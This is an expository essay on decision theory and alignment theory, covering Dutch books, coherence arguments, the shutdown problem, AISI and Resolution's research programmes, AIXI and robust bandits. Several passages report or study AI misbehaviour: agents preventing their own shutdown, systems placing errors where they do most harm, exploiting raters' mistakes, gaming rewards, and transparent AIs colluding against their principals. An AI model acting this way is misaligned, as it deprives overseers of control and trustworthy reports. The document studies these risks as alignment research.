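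A bookmaker can still exploit a halfer who evaluates the bet at each waking separately. On Sunday, Beauty pays £1.50 for a ticket worth £3 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays £1 for a ticket worth £2 if it landed heads, which is a fair price for someone whose confidence in heads is 1/2. She loses 50p either way, because after heads she has lost £1.50 and gained £1, and after tails she has gained £1.50 and lost £1 twice.

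Whether Beauty would buy the second kind of ticket depends on her theory of choice as well as her beliefs. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and buying a ticket at one waking doesn't cause her to buy one at the other. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good an outcome she should expect given that she takes it. If Beauty buys now, that is strong evidence that she buys at every waking, so an evidential halfer expects to gain £1 after heads and lose £2 after tails, and declines. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer notes that Dutch book arguments generally favour thirders but that halfers may escape in this way. He starts from a more complex game in which, according to its designer, thirders choose wrongly under either theory. He also constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision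 theorists in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017).

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) proposed working out what Beauty should do without first deciding what she should believe. In his approach, agents who know they will all make the same decision choose as if they were choosing for the whole group. The right price for a ticket then depends on what they care about. Suppose the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails, and offer each of them the tails ticket. People who want the greatest total gain should pay up to 2/3. People who care about the average gain per person should pay only up to 1/2, because the second person's gain after tails doesn't raise the average. Armstrong argued that agents who follow the theory can secure certain gains, but he did not claim that it was the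 ideal theory of decision.

Armstrong's approach settles how to act once we know the payoffs and what the agent cares about, but it doesn't show that the original question was meaningless. Beauty may wake up with nothing to bet on and still wonder whether it is Monday, and a thirder will say that she has evidence about this even if no choice depends on it. Armstrong also keeps the ordinary probability of 1/2 for the coin, so he has removed only one kind of probability from the problem.

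One can also work backwards from good decisions to beliefs. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) looks for beliefs about one's own location that would lead a causal decision theorist to follow the policy that is best when judged in advance. The paper requires the theory of belief to be independent of the agent's utility function. Without this condition, one could choose whichever belief gave the desired action, so the action would be no evidence for the belief.

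### The probability of a single event

Suppose a hospital's software gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can repeat her life to measure how often she survives. Von Mises thought that such a number had no meaning for an individual. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) requires only that no test from a chosen class can distinguish outcomes simulated from the software's predictions from real ones, much as cryptographers require that no fast test can distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones.

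Pick a random patient x, and let o be what really happens to that patient, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Let o′ be a simulated outcome that equals 1 with the predicted probability p(x). A predictor passes if every test d in the class satisfies

|Pr[d(x, o) = 1] − Pr[d(x, o′) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients have a gene that gives them a 90% chance of survival, and the rest have a 10% chance. A predictor that gives everyone 50% gets the overall survival rate right. But a test that outputs 1 when a patient has the gene and survives will output 1 for 45% of real cases and 25% of cases simulated from its predictions, so the predictor fails for ε = 0.05. If no test in the class can detect the gene, the 50% predictor passes, and so does one that gives the correct 90% and 10%, even though the two disagree about every patient.

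Suppose the hospital chooses treatments by some rule, and the loss from each treatment and outcome lies between 0 and 1. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) allows randomised tests, so a test can output 1 with a probability equal to that loss. If this test is in the class, the average loss that the predictor implies is within ε of the real average. The hospital can therefore rely on the predictor to compare treatment rules, as long as the class contains the corresponding tests, but it can't conclude that 70% is this patient's real chance.

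Dwork and colleagues also consider tests with more access to the predictor, since a test given the predictions can catch more errors. They construct predictors that pass at every level of access, but prove that the most demanding levels require more computation. Their lower bounds use methods from fine-grained complexity, a field that lost several of its hardness assumptions in October 2026.

### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

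In AI alignment, people have used the threat of sure loss to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. The starting point is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one of them, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
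- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

An agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when we can assign a numerical utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Some violations lose the agent money. For example, an agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap to the option it prefers, so after three swaps it has the option it started with and three fewer pennies.

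Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The argument is that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies, so we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. People often add that such agents will pursue goals in the world, and so will gather resources and resist being switched off.

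Rohin Shah objected to that last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. A robot that spins on the spot forever has no goal in any ordinary sense. But it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot would do after the history so far and 0 to any other action. The same construction works for any agent, so if utilities can depend on whole histories of actions, maximising expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

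In a reply, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure towards coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Training is one possible source of this pressure, because developers usually reward AI systems for results and an agent that runs in circles gets fewer results. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed agents, but it comes from how people train AI systems rather than from the theorem, which would still hold if developers rewarded running in circles.

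The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. De Finetti's concerns sure losses, but it restricts beliefs, not preferences. Wald's concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. So none of them shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid being exploited.

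Completeness requires you to be indifferent between two options whenever you prefer neither. Suppose you have no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If you were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the Lisbon job would make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. A gap seems to make you exploitable. You could swap the better-paid Lisbon job for the Oslo job because you don't prefer either, then swap the Oslo job for the worse-paid Lisbon job for the same reason. You would end up with the job you started with, at £100 a year less.

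But you didn't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a rule that such agents never choose an option they like strictly less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, you would keep Oslo after giving up the better Lisbon job. He argues that the rule protects an agent from every such exploitation of incomplete preferences and never requires it to act against a preference. He assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices.

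Shah replied that theorems always have assumptions, and that an author who summarises one in English can leave some out. He also proved a small theorem of the disputed kind, that an agent which puts a price on every swap and can't be exploited has no circular preferences, though he acknowledged that pricing every swap already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that this rules out circular preferences but doesn't establish the full transitivity that the larger theorems require, and that an argument from exploitation for full transitivity seems to require completeness too. By the end they agreed on most of the mathematics, but not on whether leaving out completeness was a serious mistake. The omission does seem serious if the argument is meant to show that future agents will have complete preferences.

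Shah's and Thornley's objections are compatible because they concern utilities assigned to different things. Shah can represent any behaviour as maximising utility if utilities can be assigned to whole histories, but the argument's conclusion is then true of everything. Thornley describes agents that can't be represented as maximising utility when utilities must be assigned to outcomes such as jobs or money. Under that restriction the conclusion does rule out some behaviour, but avoiding sure losses isn't enough to establish it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps us see how to model advanced AI.

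Completeness affects whether people can switch an AI system off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines six assumptions behind Thornley's later work, including transitivity and indifference to whether anyone has tampered with the off button. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do more good while running will tend to prevent its own shutdown. Thornley hopes to avoid this by training agents to have a preferential gap between early and late shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds a related problem in how developers collect data about human preferences. They usually make people choose between two answers without letting them say that the answers aren't comparable, and this can make a fully rational person look irrational.

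### Coherence in language models

Researchers can now test AI systems for coherence directly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books against language-model agents by checking whether an agent gives the same probability to different descriptions of an event, whether it gives a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one, and whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Andrews suggests measuring the largest guaranteed loss per pound staked. A model that gives 51% to both a statement and its negation loses at least 1p in the pound. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies in 2025, even in models that reason at length before answering, and that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. This is some evidence that more coherent models also tend to know more in practice, though a perfectly coherent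 model can still be wrong about everything.

The results for preferences are mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities to models' choices and found that larger models mostly satisfied the conditions for expected utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found high transitivity. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted on average 94% of held-out choices across seven models and four subjects. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so a ranking that predicts a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what it will work for.

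The remaining 6% of choices may not be random. If a model had one ranking plus random noise, and chose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which no single ranking with independent noise could explain. One ranking could still predict 94% of choices even if the model switches between several.

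Andrews proposes using such measures as penalties during training, which would push a model's choices towards consistency with some set of beliefs and utilities without specifying which. If developers do this, their models may become coherent whether or not any theorem requires it. But Andrews points out that the penalty would be zero for a model that coherently pursued a terrible goal. Developers would therefore still need another way to influence the model's goals.

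## Restating alignment problems for other disciplines

Nobody can yet test the AI systems that worry alignment researchers most, because those systems don't exist. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared the job to curing a disease that hasn't appeared, with no patients to examine or try drugs on. Scientists usually learn by making predictions and checking them, and engineers by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Shimi thought both methods could still help, since researchers can study present systems and toy problems, but they then have to argue that the results apply to future systems. Shimi concluded that the field should borrow every available way of producing knowledge. The main example was theoretical computer science, because its practitioners can prove things about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has written.

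### Competence and goals

In one comparison, Shimi likens the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to certain theorems, known as barriers, that block attempts to prove that P ≠ NP. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Shimi thinks it blocks a reply people often give when they first hear about alignment, that a very intelligent AI would understand what we meant and therefore do it.

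The oldest barrier dates from 1975, when Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed two oracles. P equals NP if every program can consult the first, but not if every program can consult the second. A proof relativises if it still works when every program can consult the same oracle, as Turing's proof about halting does. A relativising proof of P ≠ NP would also show that P and NP differ when programs can consult the first oracle, which is false. So no such proof exists, and a mathematician can reject a claimed one without finding the faulty step.

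A matching argument about AI needs two equally competent systems with different goals. As a small example, a chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If you reverse the scores, the same search looks for ways to lose. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a human example, in which knowing that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction doesn't turn people against contraception.

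These examples do exclude an answer that people have taken seriously, namely that understanding what we want is enough to make a system do it. But excluding it doesn't require complexity theory. Shimi's comparison adds a way to examine any hopeful argument, which is to ask whether it relies on anything besides competence. That can be hard to answer. A mathematician can check whether each step of a proof still holds when an oracle is added, but no such test exists for arguments about AI. For example, the argument that a model trained on human writing will pick up human values along with human skills relies on how the model became competent, so the thesis doesn't rule it out, and only evidence about training can settle it. The thesis also doesn't show that AI systems will have bad goals, just as the barrier is no evidence that P = NP.

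Shimi also compared smoothed analysis, which explains why the simplex algorithm is usually fast, with theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues about which goals favour seeking power. Suppose a robot can either let itself be switched off or stay on and then choose among three other outcomes. Being switched off comes first in only 6 of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes, so three quarters of the rankings favour staying on. Shimi pictures the harmless goals as rare, steep peaks that a small disturbance would knock you off. But smoothed analysis is convincing because real data contain random errors. Here too, the comparison helps mainly by showing what evidence is missing, since nobody has shown that developers pick goals as if by ranking outcomes at random. Shimi notes that Turner and colleagues didn't claim that they do.

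### MIRI's early agenda

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They wanted problems that researchers could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for safety, and that people couldn't safely leave to an AI system. In 2015 Soares explained that MIRI's researchers looked for such problems by imagining a much easier version of the task, with simple goals and almost unlimited computing power, and asking what they still couldn't do.

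Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to make as much diamond as possible. If a box that nobody could tamper with scored the computer's actions, you would know in principle how to program it to score well. It would treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that predicted the scores wrongly, and take the actions that the rest predicted would score well. But the amount of diamond is a fact about the world rather than a score. The hypotheses only predict observations, and nothing in them is labelled "carbon atom". The computer would also have to keep track of diamond after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Since more computing power wouldn't solve these problems, Soares concluded that an idea was missing.

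The precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could run it, but it gave later programmers the idea of searching a tree of moves, and they could approximate that search.

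This method removes a constraint instead of importing one. It can show that a difficulty isn't just a shortage of computing power, but it can also create difficulties. A program that searches every plan will find one that breaks open the scoring box if the box can be broken, so Soares had to make the box indestructible. A weaker program might never find such a plan. A solution that needs unlimited time may also be useless to a real AI system.

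MIRI (2024) says it began focusing on this research in 2013. It turned mainly to engineering-heavy work between 2017 and 2020, and later to policy and public communication. By then, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. This counts against a plan that needed theory to come first, though it doesn't refute the theory.

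### Problems written for specialists

The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, set out another way of finding problems in 2025. It starts with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its alignment team sketches the argument, looks for steps that nobody can yet support, and tries to turn each one into a well-defined problem for an existing field. It then funds experts in that field, who may never have worked on alignment. For a system trained by debate, a developer would have to defend four claims:

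- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The system will behave in use much as it did in training.
- It is enough for the system to be right most of the time.

Complexity theorists can work on the second claim without waiting for learning theorists to finish the first. The fourth claim shows how a correct theorem can fail to fit a new problem. Theorems in learning theory typically guarantee an error rate of at most some small ε. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions may get 1,000 wrong. If the errors are random, few of them are likely to be on the most dangerous questions. But UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to fail, so it could make all 1,000 errors on the questions where they would do the most harm. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer show that the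 system was safe.

In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems for that field, UK AISI suspects that defining some intuitive ideas in AI security mathematically could make intractable problems approachable, as defining entropy did in information theory. Entropy did so because Shannon used it to prove a limit on how short engineers could make their codes. If a weather station sends one of four reports, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Encoding the reports as 0, 10, 110 and 111 uses exactly 1.75 bits on average, and no code that can be decoded without ambiguity uses fewer.

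UK AISI would like a similar definition of honesty, which is a weaker requirement than correctness because an honest system can be mistaken. The independence of evidence might also be defined this way, since an AI system might offer ten arguments that all rest on one source. For now, the comparison with entropy is a hope. It would be justified if a definition of honesty could be used to prove a theorem about which training methods can produce honest systems.

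UK AISI launched a fund of over £15 million for this work on July 30, 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*). The fund had grown to £27 million by the time of the first 60 grants (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI gave $7.5 million and said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*).

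In an October 2025 talk, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, argued for recruiting outsiders. Edmund Lau's write-up, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, estimates that alignment research so far totals a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. A few ideas were enough to create public-key cryptography, so one good idea from a new direction might change alignment as much. Lau adds that anyone who restates a problem should explain what the new version captures and misses.

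In June 2026 Irving and colleagues launched a non-profit called Sequent, which they renamed Resolution two weeks later. Its founders include Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Ten years earlier the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had supported MIRI while expressing strong reservations about MIRI's research.

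Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the theoretical work. Its founders argue that theory suits automation because a proof can be checked. Soares and Fallenstein, however, chose their problems partly because they thought delegating those problems would be unsafe. Resolution's founders also admit that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models.

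Levine's invitation to mathematicians, dated September 13, 2026, assumes no background in AI safety. It has a section for each mathematical field, and each section ends with at least one open problem. The section for logicians concerns a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Löb's condition is therefore met, so the statement has a proof and both programs cooperate.

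Levine asks how long the proofs must be when each program can search only up to a fixed length. A logician could answer this without knowing anything about neural networks. It is less clear how much we would learn about real AI systems from the answer, because the theorem assumes programs that read each other's code and act on proofs about it. Levine presents the theorem as a proof of concept, and warns that AI systems transparent to each other could also collude against the people they work for.

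### What theory can reach

AI models have improved greatly since Shimi wrote, and researchers can now run many of the experiments that were impossible in 2021. Irving argues that these experiments still miss the most important cases. In an interview recorded in June for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Reed, 2026), Irving predicted a sharp change once models become too capable for people to check their work. A Go program trained for long enough against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and loses badly to strong players. A model trained on human ratings could likewise learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, and the danger grows as the work becomes harder to judge.

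Companies try to get close to this future by experimenting on their newest models, but Irving thinks a mathematical model can go further. When present AI systems debate each other, for example, their accuracy falls after a few exchanges, while people can debate for hours. On paper, a theorist can analyse a debate with hundreds of exchanges and ask whether the honest side would win. According to Irving, nobody has so far been able to prove that any current method of scalable oversight would work reliably at that level, even in a simplified setting.

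But results about the mathematical model apply to future systems only if those systems resemble it. Complexity theorists often assume the worst case, and Lau describes two possible worlds that differ in how appropriate that assumption is. In "Adversaria", capable systems will find and exploit any gap in our oversight, so a method has to survive the worst case. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to bring a system the rest of the way, so a method can tolerate some errors. A proof that a method fails in the worst case would rule it out in Adversaria but might matter little in Basinland. Lau says that nobody knows which world we are in, and a theorem can't settle that without evidence about how real systems learn.

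### The case for experiments

Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, disagreed with Irving about this when they both worked at OpenAI. Irving recalls that Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise if you trained a model on it and then scaled the model up. AI companies have reasons to trust experiments, since decades of progress in machine learning came mostly from trying things out.

Experiments have also found problems that theorists hadn't predicted. Beth Barnes ran debates between people at OpenAI and fixed one flaw in the rules after another, until she reached one that nobody could fix. A debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. Theorists formalized the problem only afterwards. More recently, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing it also began to praise dictators. Irving wants theorists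 to explain this result, but it came from an experiment on an existing model.

Irving replies to Amodei with the case of DeepMind's model Sparrow. Around 2022, Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems when the team also trained it to write poetry. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that generalisation probably improves with capability, but notes that models still game their rewards even though companies have tried hard to stop them. A second reply is that developers who fail to make a model more capable get a weak model and try again, whereas they may not get another chance if they fail to align a very capable one.

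That reply is a good reason to want evidence in advance, but it doesn't show that theory can supply it. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Resolution's founders say their theories describe toy models, so an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. Irving also wants better experiments with human debaters, and thinks most studies since Barnes's have been too small or too weak to detect the flaw she found.

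### Choosing problems that fit

Specialists who are invited to choose problems may also favour the ones their methods can solve. UK AISI warns that when researchers can't tell which problems are most critical, they drift towards those that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable" and neglect others that matter more to the whole. Soares and Fallenstein reported a similar complaint about their own agenda from people who thought its problems in decision theory and logic sounded like general AI theory. These people would have expected more about limiting AI systems or teaching them what people value. Soares and Fallenstein answered that a general theory would still help designers judge practical methods. But they included only tractable problems, so their agenda would have left out a vital problem that nobody knew how to start on.

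Starting from a safety case should reduce this risk, because it shows where each solution would be used and which steps nobody is working on yet. Automation may increase the risk again, since AI systems make the fastest progress on problems whose answers can be checked. Resolution's founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and no proof checker can determine whether a definition of honesty is the one we need.

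Some ideas may also be too large to define before applying them. One reader of UK AISI's agenda gave the example of systematic human error. If you describe human judgement in enough detail, almost every error has some pattern, and a full account of those patterns would be about as hard as alignment. Irving answered with a smaller problem that a complexity theorist can work on, in which people answer some unknown small fraction of questions incorrectly and the oversight method has to detect when those errors could change the result. As Irving conceded, this version still requires a big assumption about people, because somebody has to establish that the fraction is small.

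## Bounded rationality in the theory of AI agents

Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that takes the best action given what it knows, however long it takes to find that action. Real AI systems have limited time and memory. Alignment researchers want a definition of rationality that allows for these limits and is still simple enough to prove theorems about. *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), a list for mathematicians and computer scientists, has "theoretically amenable bounded rationality" as its second problem.

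### From the best action to the best program

The economist Herbert Simon brought limits on calculation into the theory of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He thought economists credited people with far more knowledge and computing ability than people have. In one example, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes an offer above it, without working out the odds of every later offer. This is a plausible account of what people do, but an engineer also needs to know how high to set the price and how much effort to spend choosing it. Deciding how long to think also takes time, so the engineer would then have to decide how long to spend on that decision.

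Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) avoids this regress by judging programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and set of environments if no other program the machine can run gets a higher average score in those environments. One of the paper's examples is a machine that sorts letters on a conveyor belt. Suppose a letter passes every two seconds. A careful program identifies 99% of the addresses correctly but needs three seconds for each, while a quick one needs one second and gets 90% right. The best action is always to put the letter in the right bin, and neither program always does that. The quick program is still the better of the two for this machine, because the careful one can't keep up with the belt.

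A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a bounded-optimal one always exists. Finding it may be much harder than the task it performs, such as sorting letters, and a slightly faster machine may have a completely different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. For both standards, somebody has to supply the environments and the scores, and choosing the scores is a large part of the alignment problem.

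### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach and removed the limits altogether. His agent, AIXI, interacts with an unknown environment in turns. On each turn it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are the programs that could be producing the percepts, and each hypothesis ν has a starting weight w(ν) that is larger for shorter programs. AIXI predicts with the weighted average

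ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward according to ξ. A program that is ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. It catches up if it correctly predicts ten binary digits that the rival treats as coin tosses. (Soares's Jupiter-sized computer worked in much the same way, with a limit on the length of the programs.)

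No algorithm can calculate ξ exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that we can list all the programs but, by an argument like Turing's, no algorithm can pick out the ones that will keep making predictions forever. The average therefore has to include programs that stop, and we can only approximate it from below.

This also means that none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world containing AIXI or another agent like it, because the hypotheses are all programs and AIXI is not. The same problem arises for an agent that considers only programs taking at most a million steps per turn. Running all of them takes the agent far more than a million steps, so no hypothesis describes the agent. Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses, therefore fails whenever the environment contains an agent of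 the same kind.

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents the world as a universal computer. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a grid. However large the patch is, the rest of the world has more capacity, so the agent can't hold a complete model of it.

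### Alice, Bob and the grain of truth

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate the difficulty using two players, Alice and Bob, who play a known game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may have to be more complex than anything in H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's is not, and Alice is trying to learn a strategy she has ruled out. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a class that avoids this problem, so that each player's beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the other actually does.

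A small class of strategies can contain a best response to the belief that the other player is using a strategy from that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, retell an example in which Alice and Bob repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Let H contain the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. If Bob believes Alice is using one of these, he should cooperate until one round before she is likely to defect, and then defect, which is also a strategy in H. But H leaves out nearly everything people do in such games, including forgiving a single defection.

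The class of all computable strategies fails because no computable strategy can learn to predict every computable opponent. For any computable method of predicting Bob's next move, there is a program that runs the method and makes the opposite move. The class of all strategies is too large, because nobody can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around the argument about opposite moves. They gave every program access to the same "reflective" oracle, which answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability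 greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues use one to define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. If the players know the game and play it repeatedly, their strategies approach an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If they don't know the game, they can still approach such an equilibrium through Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random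 according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. A 2016 paper by some of the same researchers had already announced a solution, but Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that it neither stated nor proved Kalai and Lehrer's version quite correctly.

These strategies are "limit-computable", meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on the right probabilities, but nobody can ever tell how far off the current guess is. The players must also share one oracle, and because more than one exists, something has to determine which one they use. Wyeth and colleagues call the grain of truth problem solved, but Kosoy and Pathak, who cite their paper, say it remains open because they want a general and natural class. The 2025 result shows that very capable agents could hold consistent beliefs about one another, though it doesn't provide a strategy that a computer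 could follow.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to model the agent as part of its own environment. The agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so what an agent learns about itself can be evidence about others. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. It treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, as an evidential decision theorist would. Worlds with several similar agents also take less code to describe than worlds with different ones, so an agent that favors short programs expects others to resemble it.

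### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy instead allows a hypothesis to specify only some features of the environment and lets an imaginary adversary choose the rest. AIXI arguably uses such hypotheses already. When one of its programs stops making predictions, the probabilities that program gives to the possible next observations add up to less than one. Researchers have sometimes interpreted the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is as natural to treat the shortfall as ignorance and consider every way of assigning the missing probability.

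Kosoy developed the idea for bandit problems, named after slot machines. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, without knowing how much reward each one gives.

1. Before play starts, the adversary picks the true hypothesis h from a list that the learner knows, but doesn't reveal which one it is.
2. In each round, the learner chooses an arm.
3. The adversary chooses any probability distribution over outcomes that h allows for that arm.
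4. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution. The learner sees it and receives a known reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

Suppose a shop orders from one of two suppliers each day and earns 1 if the goods arrive on time. There are two hypotheses about how often they do:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 60% to 90% | 70% to 75% | 0.70, from B |
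| Hypothesis 2 | 80% to 90% | 70% to 75% | 0.80, from A |

Let V be the best guarantee under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R = T·V − (expected total reward).

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and the shop starts with A. If 85% of A's goods arrive on time, the shop can't tell which hypothesis is true, but it is doing better than both guarantees and has no reason to find out. If that share drops to 60%, the average soon counts against hypothesis 2, and the shop can switch to B. The learner only has to discover the features of the world that the adversary uses to hurt it.

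This only weakens realizability, because the list must still include a true partial description. A looser description gives a weaker guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a hypothesis that let Bob do anything would guarantee Alice no more than she gets when both defect.

Kosoy and Pathak looked for a case solvable in polynomial time. In their linear case, arms and outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. They also require that the solution set never be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has reason to think possible. It chooses the arm whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best, plays it for n rounds and averages the outcomes.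 If the combination of that arm and the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

Ignoring constants, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid at most log n times, and each block of n rounds with an enlargement adds at most n to the regret. In any other block the average is off by about 1/√n, which adds √n to the regret, and there are about T/n such blocks. The total is n log n + T/√n. Choosing n = T^(2/3) makes it about T^(2/3), apart from logarithms, or about 10,000 over a million rounds. A better version ends a block as soon as the results are clearly surprising, which reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the researchers' notes. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

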